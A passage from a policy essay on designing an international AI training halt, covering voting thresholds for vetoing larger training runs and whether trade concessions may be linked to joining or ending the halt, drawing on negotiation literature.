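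The larger the possible harm, the stronger the case for a veto. If a mistake could end in human extinction, even frequent delays might be acceptable. But a veto prevents such mistakes only if the state holding it recognises the danger and would not approve training in exchange for unrelated concessions such as lower tariffs.

The parties could require fewer objections to block a rise in the permitted size of training runs as the danger grows. Blocking the early rises, to sizes that developers already understood, might take seven objections, and blocking later rises beyond anything tested might take only four. A holdout would then need three allies at the riskiest stages, so linkage would be easier there than at the early stages, but no state could attempt it alone.

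### Allowing linkage at entry and barring it at exit

A ban on all linkage might prevent a halt from starting. In *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979), Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued that governments can use linkage in place of direct payments when an agreement would benefit one side much more than the other. In a hypothetical case, government A would refuse a halt alone and government B would refuse a tariff cut alone, but both would gain from the package.

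| | Joining the halt | Tariff cut | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | −20 | +30 | +10 |
| State B | +50 | −10 | +40 |

James Sebenius's *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) showed that adding issues or parties can create room for agreement or destroy it. If A's parliament would never accept a deal on fishing rights, adding them to the package could cause the halt to fail as well. Christina Davis's *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004) studied American negotiations with Japan and the EU over farm trade between 1970 and 1999. It found that linking agriculture to other sectors made liberalisation more likely, partly because industries that wanted the wider deal then had a reason to oppose their own country's farm lobby. Trade talks are quite different from an AI halt, but linkage could also build support for a halt if, for example, carmakers wanted a tariff cut that depended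 on their government joining one.

These arguments mostly support linkage when states join, because a state can still refuse the package, so a deal normally has to benefit both sides. A demand made once the halt is in force does not have to do so. States may also face pressure over joining, however, since Finke expects signatories to press those that stay out.

The parties could therefore bargain freely over trade, security and money before signing, and then let only the listed safety conditions determine when the halt ends. If a tariff cut that State B promised State A ended with the halt, A would have a reason to prolong the halt, so the cut should have its own end date. If B broke its promise, A should be able to withdraw trade benefits of similar value but not to delay resumption. WTO members can already retaliate in roughly this way.

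Some decisions have to be made during the halt itself. Finke, for example, would have the parties agree on the conditions for relaxing the halt while it is in force. Settling those conditions before signing would keep them from becoming another occasion for demands, but the parties would then have to write them when they knew least about how to make AI safe. They could reduce this problem by agreeing at the start that the certifier's proposed conditions will take effect unless seven parties object on safety grounds.

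A ban on tying unrelated demands to the end of a halt would be hard to enforce on its own, because two governments could sign a trade agreement in the week the halt ends and deny any connection. The voting rule matters more, since a state that cannot block resumption by itself has little leverage. The ban would still give other parties a rule to cite if a government made its demand openly, as the American and British governments did over Iraq.
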